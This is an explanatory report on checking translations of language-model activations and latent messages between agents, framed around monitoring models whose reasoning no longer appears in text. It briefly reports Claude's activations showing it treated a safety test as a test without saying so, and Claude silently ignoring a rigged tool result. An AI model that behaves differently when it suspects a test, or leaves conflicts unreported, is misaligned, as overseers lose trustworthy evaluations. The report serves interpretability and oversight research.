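# Validating translations of machine-internal messages without ground truth

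## What is being translated, and why there is no answer key

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them, and the model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers have built several methods that translate these vectors into English. Nobody has a correct translation to compare the results with, so researchers have also had to invent ways of checking them.

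An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position in its input. In a large model it has thousands of entries. Anyone who runs the model can read all of them exactly, unlike the activity of a living brain, but they are difficult to interpret because they have no labels.

Vectors can also pass between models in systems made up of several agents, where each agent is a model working on part of a shared task. Most such agents write to one another in ordinary text, but vectors from one agent can instead be fed directly into another's network. A vector or set of vectors that replaces text in this way is a latent message. "Neuralese" is the informal name for latent messages, and many people also use it for a single model's unwritten reasoning. Despite the name, nobody has shown that neuralese is a language with words and a grammar. One vector may represent many things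 at once, or something that has no short name in English.

In this report, a translator is any method that turns an activation or a latent message into words or a labelled property. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property. The most ambitious are language models that write whole paragraphs about a vector.

Translators have moved from research into the audits that developers run before releasing a model. Anthropic used one that writes whole paragraphs in its pre-release audits of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that translator costs too much to run over every token of a long transcript, or to monitor a model on a large scale during training. Developers usually oversee a language model by reading its outputs and written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*,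 Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to work less well because more of the processing now happens without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lindsey, methods that monitor a model by reading its activations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), discussing monitoring in general, says that the efficacy and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

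Safety testing shows most clearly why the accuracy of a translation matters. In one test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude was treating the situation as a test, although Claude never wrote this. Anthropic reported a figure under 1% for real conversations. If the translations are right, good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence about behaviour in use, but developers who rely on wrong translations may discount a sound test.

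### One activation and a candidate translation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. An activation is a vector with thousands of entries, and this one might begin 0.013, −0.021, 0.004, 0.017 (invented figures). Their translator was a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together so that one describes an activation and the other rebuilds the activation from the description.

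The description was several short paragraphs long. It described the text as playful children's verse about an animal after some carrots, with a next line that would probably end in "rabbit". It also presented "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as a quotation from the text, but those words were not in the prompt. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Translations of activations are hard to score because the established scores for translation between human languages depend on parallel texts or bilingual speakers, and neither exists for activations. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002, counts how many short runs of words a machine's output shares with professional translations. Newer scores can work without a reference translation, but they are trained on ratings from people who read both languages.

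Researchers make substitutes for parallel texts. For their translator's initial training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text short at random points and paired the activation at the last token with a summary of everything up to that point, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Other groups train on questions about an activation, such as what instructions the model had received, and take the answers from the source text. In both cases the English side of the pair describes what the model read. A summary may therefore mention details the network has dropped by that layer, and may well lack things the network has worked out that the text leaves unstated.

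The model itself is the nearest thing to a native speaker, since its later layers use these vectors all the time, but using a vector is different from describing one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried an untrained copy of the model as the translator, feeding it the activation where a token would normally go, it produced nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer vector in that position. After training, it writes fluent English, but someone still has to check whether the translation is accurate.

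### Three things a translation can be true of

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes truths about the input text, truths determined by the activation itself, and truths about the model's processing as a whole, such as what it plans or intends. Another case from Anthropic shows how much these can differ. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to run the calculation in a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

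The claim that the tool returned 492 is about the input, and anyone can check it in the transcript. The claim that the activation at some position holds 491 as the answer is about the activation. The claim that Claude reported 491 because it went back to an answer it had worked out earlier, instead of using the tool's result, is about processing. The translations suggested this last explanation to the researchers, who checked it with attribution graphs, a separate and also fallible technique that estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graphs supported the explanation but indicated that the model drew on both numbers, and more strongly on its own.

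The activation and the processing need separate treatment because a network can encode a fact that no later layer uses. A translation that reports such a fact is true of the activation, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the fact drove the model's behaviour. Denamganaï argues that only claims about the input can be checked without access to what the model knows. An experimenter who labels the other kinds of claim true or false has either solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model represents internally when nobody can check the answer from outside) or assumed that the problem does not arise.

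Anthropic cautions that a translator that invents details of the input text may also invent details of the model's reasoning, where the error is harder to catch. Accuracy about the text is weaker evidence that the translator is right about the reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary language model that simply read the input would probably score well on all five of their quantitative tests, so a high score does not show that the translator used anything beyond what can be inferred from the text.

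A translation can also be false about the input but faithful to the model's activations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Translations of its activations indicated that the user's first language was "really" Russian, based on slight and spurious cues in the text. A grader comparing those translations with the transcript would have marked them as inventions. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This makes it likely that the translations faithfully reflected a mistake the model was making.

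### Faithful, plausible and sufficient

A translation is faithful if it is true of what the activation encodes or does, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Plausible translations are easy to produce because the most expressive translators are language models, which learn to write text that fits its surroundings. The description of the couplet also contained the line "Can you fix this poem? I need some rhymes", which nobody had written, though it is what somebody might write above a half-finished couplet.

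Truth can be cheap as well. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation in a language model and tells a reader nothing. Denamganaï therefore adds a measure of informativeness. Let μ(c) be the probability that a description c is true of an activation drawn at random. The informativeness of c is then

I(c) = −log μ(c)

A description true of every activation has μ = 1 and informativeness 0. One true of one activation in a thousand has informativeness of about 6.9, using natural logarithms. The informativeness of independent claims adds, so combining a claim true of one activation in ten (2.3) with one true of one in a hundred (4.6) also gives 6.9. A good translation has to be both true and informative, but these goals conflict because each added detail is another chance to be wrong.

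A translation is sufficient for a purpose if it carries enough information to predict or rebuild something, whether or not its claims are true. For example, every statement in a paragraph about a pet shop in Leeds could be false of the couplet, but if the paragraph contained the word "rabbit", a reader would still guess the coming rhyme. An extreme case would be a cipher, where the choice of wording encodes the activation's numbers and the ordinary meaning of the sentences plays no part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. A translation can also be true but sufficient for almost nothing, such as "the model is processing text".

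### Quine's linguist

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the classic account of translation without a key in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist with no interpreter arrives among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when speakers agree. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Speakers who meant any of these would agree on the same occasions. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it.

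The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local words for "same" and "one". A rival translator can render the supposed word for "same" as "belongs to the same animal as" and still take "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with one another. He also made the stronger claim that, beyond those dispositions, there is no fact about which manual is right.

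Philosophers have disputed both steps. Noam Chomsky replied that evidence leaves more than one theory open in every science, including physics, and that translation is no special case. Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the way words combine narrows the possible translations. A brown rabbit with one white foot has a white part, so if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should accept "white gavagai" as a description of that animal. If they refuse, the "rabbit part" translation needs further adjustment.

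Someone translating an activation has far better evidence than the linguist, because they can copy the model, rerun it on the same input, change a single word of the prompt, or alter the vector and watch the output. For example, the activation at the line break could mean that the model is set to end the next line on "rabbit", that the passage is about rabbits, or that a word rhyming with "grab it" is due. The one completed couplet fits all three readings. Changing the prompt or editing the vector can distinguish them, because each reading implies something different about what the model will write next.

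None of this refutes Quine, who held in a 1970 paper that translation would stay indeterminate even if we knew every physical fact. But the translations left in dispute agree on every observable consequence, so a monitor doesn't need to choose between them. Claude will act the same whether its vector stands for rabbits or for undetached rabbit parts. Quine's argument also doesn't make all translations equally good, and the white jacket translation is still wrong.

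In practice, researchers test a limited number of inputs and edits. Two translations that agree on all of those may differ on the next one, which may come from real use instead of a laboratory. A test's value depends on which rival translations it could have ruled out.

Researchers have used six main kinds of test to validate translations. In a substitution test, they give the receiver the translation in place of the original message and check whether it behaves as before. In a prediction test, a person or a model who has only the translation tries to predict what the network will do. In an intervention test, researchers change an activation or a message and check whether behaviour shifts as the translation implies it should. In a reconstruction test, a second model turns the English back into a vector, and researchers measure how close it is to the original. In an agreement test, they check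 whether repeated translations of one vector, different translators, or readers of the same translation agree. Finally, they can train a model to have a known secret or rule, which gives them an answer key for that model only.

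## Translating the messages of trained agents by the beliefs they cause

Agents that train together on a shared task can develop a way of communicating that nobody designed. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) developed a method for translating the agents' messages into English phrases. They checked the translations with a substitution test that scored how well a listener did with them.

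In one game, two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, although neither can see the other. A small neural network drives each car. At every step it takes in the car's position and goal, its memory from the step before, and the latest message from the other car. It outputs an estimated value for each possible move, a new memory, and a message of 64 numbers.

The messages mean nothing at first. Both agents receive the same reward, and because a message is a vector (a list of numbers), the training algorithm can trace the effect of a bad move back through the listener's network and the message into the speaker's network, then adjust both networks. Over many games, the speaker learns to send different vectors in different situations, and the listener learns to act on the differences. The researchers added random noise to every message so that the agents could not rely on tiny differences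 between vectors.

The cars might report their exact coordinates at every step, or they might announce only when they enter and leave the intersection. Either would prevent collisions, so good driving does not reveal which code they use.

### Matching beliefs

Andreas and colleagues count a message and a phrase as translations of each other if both would give a listener the same belief about the world. A belief here is a set of probabilities, one for each situation the speaker might be in. Let x_a be what the speaker observes, x_b what the listener observes, and z the message. A listener who knows how often speakers send z in each situation can find the belief β with Bayes' rule:

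β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) · p(x_a | x_b)

The first factor on the right is the chance that a speaker in situation x_a sends z. The second is the chance of that situation given what the listener can already see. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener scales the results to add up to 1. The formula works whether z is a phrase or a vector.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one belief is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they separate:

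D(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x) · log( β(x) / β′(x) )

A phrase might match a message in one situation by luck, so the score for translating the vector z as the phrase z′ is an average:

q(z, z′) = E[ D( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) | z, z′ ]

E averages over the situations in the game, giving most weight to those where both the vector and the phrase are likely. A vector's translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

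A real game has too many situations to sum over, so the researchers estimate q by sampling. They draw a situation for the speaker and one for the listener, then draw several "distractors", other situations the speaker could have been in as far as the listener can tell. They look up how likely the vector and the phrase are in the true situation and in each distractor. They scale these likelihoods into two beliefs, one from the vector and one from the phrase, compute the divergence between them, and average over many draws. They repeat this for every phrase on a fixed list.

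The probabilities come from two networks, one trained to imitate the agent's messages and the other trained on records of what people said while playing the same game. The method requires agents and people to face the same situations, but nobody has to pair vectors with sentences.

The researchers use an example about shapes to explain why they matched the listener's beliefs rather than its actions. A speaker describes one of three shapes to a listener, who then pulls a lever marked "large" or "small". One shape has few sides and is large. The other two have many sides, but only one of them, a hexagon, is large. The listener's language has only two words, "few" and "many". If the speaker means the hexagon, "many" is the more accurate translation but leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. A translator built only to preserve success would choose "few", which is false but guarantees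 that the listener pulls the right lever.

### A worked example

Suppose the other car is equally likely to be approaching the intersection, inside it, or past it, and the listener sees nothing that indicates which. The invented figures below give the chance, in each situation, that an agent sends a certain vector and that a person says each of two phrases.

| | Approaching | Inside | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
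| Agent sends the vector | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Person says "crossing now" | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Person says "ok" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Scaling each row to add up to 1 gives the beliefs. The vector produces (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), "crossing now" produces (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), and "ok" produces one third for each situation, since people say it equally often everywhere. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

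- "crossing now": 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.70) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) = −0.0405 + 0.1068 − 0.0405 ≈ 0.026
- "ok": 0.10 ln(0.10/0.333) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.333) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.333) = −0.1204 + 0.7004 − 0.1204 ≈ 0.46

Belief matching therefore picks "crossing now", although people rarely say it.

Conventional machine translation would pick the phrase that most often occurs alongside the vector. In the situations where the agent sends this vector, a person says "ok" 40% of the time and "crossing now" about 12% of the time (0.10 × 0.03 + 0.80 × 0.14 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.118), so this method would pick "ok", even though it gives the listener no information.

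People and agents may also choose to talk about different things in the same situation, so filler words are not the only problem. In a talk about the work, Andreas and colleagues gave the example of a hard equation to which one speaker answers "yes" and another answers "not sure". A co-occurrence method would treat the two answers as translations of each other because they go with the same equation. Belief matching can also find a rare match. If some of the human players use the agents' strategy, in words that the other players never use, then their phrases have the lowest q, however rare those phrases are.

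### How a small divergence limits lost reward

Although q takes no account of what the listener does, Andreas and colleagues proved that close beliefs limit the cost of a translation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and q is at most D, then

expected reward with the translation ≥ expected reward with the original message − √(2D)

The proof converts divergence into total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality bounds that gap by √(D/2) on average. A gap in belief changes an action's expected reward by at most the same amount. The listener may both overrate the action it takes and underrate the one it should have taken, so the error counts twice, which gives a bound of 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

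In the worked example, the limit is 0.23 for "crossing now" and 0.96 for "ok". Suppose the listener earns 1 for waiting while the other car is inside the intersection, 1 for driving on when it is not, and 0 otherwise. With the original vector, the listener waits and is right 80% of the time. After "crossing now" it also waits, so the translation loses no reward. After "ok" it believes the intersection is probably clear, drives on, and is right only 20% of the time, losing 0.60 in expected reward. The limit is loose, and once D reaches 0.5 it allows the listener to lose the entire reward.

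The theorem covers idealised games with one message and one action, in which the listener knows accurately how speakers use their messages and chooses the best action for its belief. The proof also relies on a condition that the theorem doesn't state. It averages divergence over situations where both the vector and the phrase are likely, but it averages reward over the listener's situations in general. If people rarely say a phrase in some situation where the agent sends the vector, that situation barely counts towards q, so the phrase can score close to 0 and still mislead the listener there.

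### Three games

In the colour game, both players see two colours and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. The bird game works the same way with two photographs. The English messages for the colour game were single words from an existing survey of colour names, and those for the bird game were the 50 most common two-word phrases from existing descriptions of birds. For the driving game, the researchers paid pairs of people to play 382 games in an imaginary thick fog, using messages of one to three words.

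The researchers trained a simple model of a human listener to score English translations of agent messages. The model estimates how well a set of words fits a situation, and it agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving. In the other direction, the agents received translations of messages that people had already written, so no live person played through the translator.

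The listener had to choose between two situations, so guessing scores 0.50. In the driving game this meant working out which of two situations the speaker had been in. *Translating Neuralese* compares belief matching with randomly chosen translations and with co-occurrence:

| Game and direction | Random | Co-occurrence | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to simulated human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
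| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Birds, agent to simulated human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving, agent to simulated human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Without a translator, pairs of agents scored 1.00 on colours, 0.95 on birds and 0.85 on driving. The simulated human listener, given human messages, scored 0.83, 0.77 and 0.77.

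Belief matching did best in every row, and on colours the simulated human understood translated agents slightly better than it understood people (0.86 against 0.83). Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in the data. The comparison may also favour the agents because people in the colour survey named one colour at a time, with no second colour to distinguish it from. The translations were often sensible. One colour message came out as "magenta, hot, rose" and another as "olive, puke, pea". The bird messages appeared to be about size and colour.

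For driving, the researchers also tested performance in the game. They replayed a recorded person's moves and messages exactly, translated the messages for an agent driving the other car, and measured the reward and the share of games completed. The recorded person could not react to the agent's messages.

| Translation of the human's messages | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.35 | 64% |
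| Co-occurrence | 1.49 | 67% |
| Belief matching | 1.54 | 67% |
| None needed (two agents) | 1.93 | 71% |

### How a false translation can pass the substitution test

The driving results show that a substitution score, here the share of games completed, can be a poor measure of accuracy. Agents that received random phrases still completed 64% of their games, only seven points less than two agents sharing their own code. Co-occurrence scored 0.45 at telling the agent which situation the human was in, which is worse than guessing, yet the agent completed as many games with it as with belief matching.

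One explanation is that the listener can use context to compensate for a bad message. An agent that can see the road and its own position can avoid many accidents by driving carefully, whatever it hears. Context can also make a belief-matching score misleadingly good. If the listener's own observation x_b nearly determines the other car's position, then nearly every phrase leads to nearly the same belief, and q is small for all of them. Random translations are a useful control because they show how good the score can be when the translation doesn't preserve the message's content. Researchers can also test in situations where the listener cannot guess the answer without the message.

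Reward may also depend on only a small part of a message. A listener choosing between a pink and a green needs one bit of information, so a translation that got the general hue right and everything else wrong would earn full reward. The method also always returns the closest phrase from a fixed list of 50 bird phrases, even if none is close, and a reader who sees only that phrase cannot tell whether it is close. Printing the value of q next to the translation would help.

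Belief matching compares beliefs about what the speaker observes, so it captures a message about the speaker's plan only as far as the plan follows from the observation. To simplify their model of the agent's messages, the researchers left out the agent's memory, so the method misses anything the agent says because of earlier events. β also describes an ideal listener who draws every available conclusion from a message, whereas a real network may ignore part of it.

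Two agents can coordinate perfectly without meaning the same thing by a signal. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw whether the state was red or green and sent a signal, and the receiver then opened or closed a switch without seeing the state. Neither agent knew which action was correct for which state, and the sender never saw what the receiver did. After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the full reward. In about 40% of the runs, however, one agent used a signal for red that the other used for green. These pairs still succeeded because each agent had learned to respond correctly to its partner's signals.

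Adding a third agent exposed the mismatch. After another 10,000 rounds, average reward across all the runs had reached only 0.80, and the pairs with opposite readings were the ones that failed to adapt. Three agents that trained together from the start earned 0.99 and used the signals the same way in nearly every round. Both players in *Translating Neuralese* use the same policy, which rules out this mismatch. A translator that works with one partner may still depend on that partner's habits, so it is worth testing with others.

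Conversations between people can also succeed with a poor translation, so *Ouvia* (2026), a framework for testing speech translation, uses a bilingual validator to check the translation separately. No such validator exists for a code that two networks invented.

### Keeping the message and changing the scene

Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, designed a stricter check that compares a message and a phrase in new scenes. In the scene that prompted them, a message and a phrase that both identify the right objects will agree even if their meanings differ. If the target is the only red object and also the only triangle, "red" and "triangle" both fit, much as "rabbit" and "rabbit part" both fitted for Quine's linguist. In a new scene with a red square, "red" applies to the square and "triangle" doesn't.

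In Andreas and Klein's game, a speaker network sees up to 20 objects and is told which are targets. It sends a vector of 64 numbers to a listener network, which sees the objects and decides whether each is a target. People had described the same scenes in English, and each description came with a logical formula that determines which objects it covers in any scene. Andreas and Klein took the most common human description of a scene and the speaker's vector for that scene. They gave the listener the same vector with other scenes and compared its choices with those the description implied. Because they used the real listener, the test depends on what the network does with the vector rather than on what an ideal reasoner could infer from it.

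The human descriptions correctly predicted 92% of the listener's decisions about single objects. They were right about every object in a scene 63% of the time, and for 35% of messages they were right about every object in every scene sampled. A crude rival theory, that the listener accepts only exact copies of the original targets, scored 74%, 27% and 5%. The human descriptions clearly capture much of what the vectors do. But the networks were almost perfect at the original task, so testing only on the original scenes would have made nearly all the descriptions look correct, including the roughly two thirds that failed on at least one other scene.

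Andreas and Klein then used pairs of messages with opposite meanings, such as "red" and "not red", to estimate a single linear transformation that should negate any message vector. When they applied it to new vectors, the listener's decisions matched the negated description for 97% of objects and 81% of whole scenes, and in every scene for 45% of messages. With similar transformations for "and" and "or", about nine decisions in ten matched, but only 37% and 19% of messages, respectively, matched in every scene. These tests used only vectors that already behaved like some known description, so they are weak evidence about messages with no English equivalent.

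### Translating without shared situations

Belief matching needs people and agents to play the same game. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They class the 2017 method as using parallel data because its messages and phrases come from the same games, although Andreas and colleagues said they had no such data.

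In the newer game, a sender looks at a photograph and sends six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and a receiver picks the photograph out of ten. Trained pairs chose correctly between 71% and 80% of the time, depending on how similar the ten photographs were. Levy and colleagues collected the messages and a separate set of English captions, and gave the translation system no information about which messages and captions matched. They trained the system on English, then on the agents' messages, and finally on round trips. In a round trip, the system translates a message into English and learns to recover the original message from the translation, or does the same starting from English. At the same time, it learns to repair text with missing or shuffled words. This training pushes the system towards fluent captions that preserve information, but round trips would not correct a consistent mistake,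 such as swapping two animals throughout.

The researchers scored each translation against five human captions of the photograph and kept the best match. BLEU, the word-overlap score, ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 out of 100 across the four versions of the game. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and the same system scored 5.65 on real Chinese captions. The researchers also used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. The translations scored 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for human captions.

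These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness, because the sender may have described something about the photograph that the caption leaves out. The problem is clearest in the version where all ten photographs show the same kind of thing. If every picture contains a giraffe, the word "giraffe" doesn't help the receiver, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size. A translation that mentions a giraffe would still match the caption. This version got a BLEU score of 7.4, higher than the version with related but different animals.

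Part of the gap between trained and untrained agents may also come from the trained agents' translations sounding like captions, rather than from their matching the right photograph. None of the word sequences measured in the translations of untrained agents' messages appeared in the training captions, which suggests that those translations did not resemble captions. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph would separate the two effects.

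Some errors in the examples look like fluent guesses. The system translated a Chinese caption about two zebras as a herd of elephants in a green field. It translated an agent's message about a white table with a laptop and a monitor as a table with a laptop "and a mouse", and it described a woman with a tennis racket as a man. The sender may never have encoded the player's sex, in which case the translator supplied it. As future work, Levy and colleagues propose a substitution test in which a message is translated into English and back into symbols, and the receiver then judges how much of the original detail is left.

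*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) offers a check that needs neither captions nor a receiver. The method was developed with whales in mind but applies to any exchange with several turns. A translator handles each turn without seeing the others, and a language model judges whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order than shuffled. Invented translations should do no better than chance, since they have no connection to each other. In tests on human languages with little training data and on ten artificial languages, where correct translations exist, the scores correlated highly with scores based on those translations.

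The order test is of little use when messages are simple. If cows only repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translator would score no better than chance, and a game in which the sender transmits one message has no order to shuffle. The driving game would suit the test better because its exchanges run over many steps. Even there, a translator that consistently swapped "north" and "south" could produce a conversation in a sensible order.

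## Messages language-model agents send as vectors: does the receiver use them?

The agents in *Translating Neuralese* had to develop a code because they started without a language. Agents built from language models already share English, but several research groups have replaced their text messages with vectors. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen such methods. One motive is speed, since the agents no longer have to write and read messages token by token. Another is capacity. One token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the thousands of numbers in an activation could in principle hold more than 40,000. The drawback is that people can no longer read the messages.

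*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one language model plans a household task and another carries it out. The sender writes a plan, and Interlat records the last-layer activation from which the sender computed each token, so a 200-token plan yields 200 vectors. A small trained network called an adapter rescales the vectors, and Interlat inserts them into the receiver's prompt in place of the plan's text. The receiver then types commands such as "open" and "take" into ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house, and fails if it has not finished the task within 20 steps.

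Du and colleagues also gave the receiver the wrong vectors, or none. These are the success rates for a receiver built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters:

| What the receiver got | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for its own task | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Nothing | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Vectors for a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random vectors with the original mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% |

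On seen tasks, vectors from the right task beat vectors from another task by nine points, so the receiver was using something specific to the task. The evidence is weaker on unseen tasks, where random vectors came within half a point of the real ones. Those random vectors may still have carried some information, because Du and colleagues matched their mean and covariance to those of the real message.

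Part of this sensitivity comes from training. Du and colleagues rewarded the receiver for changing its output probabilities when its own task's message was replaced with another task's. They measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in belief matching. When they removed this reward, success fell to 58.8% on seen tasks and 60.7% on unseen ones. They report that the receiver learned to ignore the vectors and rely on its written task description.

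"Take the apple, then heat it" might still be a faithful translation of the vectors sent to a receiver that ignores them, but it would not explain why the receiver heated the apple, which it would have done anyway. Before using a translation to explain an exchange between two agents, researchers need to know whether the receiver uses the message.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that the sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening means that the messages change the receiver's behaviour. They found a case where agents learned positive signalling without positive listening.

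Their agents played simple games in pairs. In each round, both agents saw a fresh table of random payoffs, which gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions. They took turns to send one symbol and then acted at the same time. Lowe and colleagues measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message m and its next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log( p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) )

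Speaker consistency (SC) is 0 when the message carries no information about the action. In games with two actions per player, SC reached about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. One agent's messages visibly signaled its next move.

The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random symbol before it reached the receiver. Signalling could not help these agents, yet SC was still 0.198. This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, and those layers had learned to separate situations that called for different actions. Even an untrained message output reflected some of that separation, giving an SC of 0.171. When the researchers used a separate network for messages, SC fell to 0.028.

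Researchers tested whether agents listen by changing the message and measuring how much the receiving agent's action probabilities changed. In 89% of the two-action games, the influence was within 2% of the value for no effect. With eight actions, this was true of 99.9% of games. The agents had little reason to listen, because a separate network could predict the opponent's move about as well from the payoff table alone as with the message added.

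Translating these symbols as "I am about to play the first action" would often be right about the sender. The translation would also pass a belief-matching test, which is based on what an ideal listener could conclude. Neither fact would show that the message had any effect.

Switching the channel off is a poor way to test whether the receiver uses its messages. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its messages become zeros simply because it has never received such an input. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that a channel may help agents learn by giving their networks extra capacity, even if they never communicate through it. A better test replaces the message with a realistic one that has the wrong content.

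### The causal audit

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, July 2026) applies this idea to LatentMAS, a system introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). In LatentMAS, copies of one model play roles such as planner, critic and solver, with no extra training. Each upstream agent reads the question and then "thinks" for a set number of steps by feeding its last-layer activation back in as its next input, without choosing a word. It then passes on its key-value cache, which stores two kinds of vector for each position and layer. Later positions use the key to decide how much attention to pay to that position, and the value is the information they draw from it. The receiver continues as if it had processed the sender's input and thoughts itself. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than the single-model and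 text-based systems they compared it with.

Zhang and Emu kept the receiver and its prompt fixed and gave it one of four messages:

- no message;
- a message the sender produced for a different question in the same test, of roughly the same length;
- a message the receiver generated for itself on the current question, with the same amount of computation;
- the sender's real message for the current question.

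They defined five measurements:

| Measurement | Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's own answer is correct | Whether the message encodes that fact |
| Positive listening | Receiver's predictions with the real message and with none | Effect of having a message |
| Causal influence of communication | Receiver's predictions with the real message and another question's | Effect of which message it is |
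| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message and another question's | Value of content about this question |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the real message and the receiver's own | Value of having a separate sender |

The total effect on accuracy then splits exactly into two parts:

accuracy(real) − accuracy(none) = [accuracy(other) − accuracy(none)] + [accuracy(real) − accuracy(other)]

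The first bracket is the effect that remains when the message is about the wrong question. The second is the content-attributable gain. Zhang and Emu tested Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH-500 (competition maths) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). The effects are in percentage points:

| Test and model | Questions × runs | Total | Other question's message | Content gain |
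|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, receiving a message about the wrong question lowered the 4B model's score by six points, and the right content recovered five of them. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. The total effect is small because the two nearly cancel.

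On MATH-500, the 4B model solved nine more of the 60 problems with the real messages than with none. Messages about other problems would have accounted for five of those nine on average. The interval for the content gain runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, or from a quarter of a problem to seven and a half problems, so the data barely establish that the content helped. For the 8B model, the interval includes zero, but the samples were too small to show that any of these gains on GSM8K or MATH-500 was negligible, which Zhang and Emu defined as within one point of zero.

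The self-substitution gap is the difference between how well the receiver does with the sender's message and how well it does with its own. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver did two points better with its own message, although the interval includes zero. The content about the question was useful, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. On MATH-500, the 8B receiver did ten points better with the sender's message (interval 2.50 to 20.00), although the content gain was only 1.88. The receiver therefore did worse with its own message about the right problem than with the sender's messages about the wrong ones.

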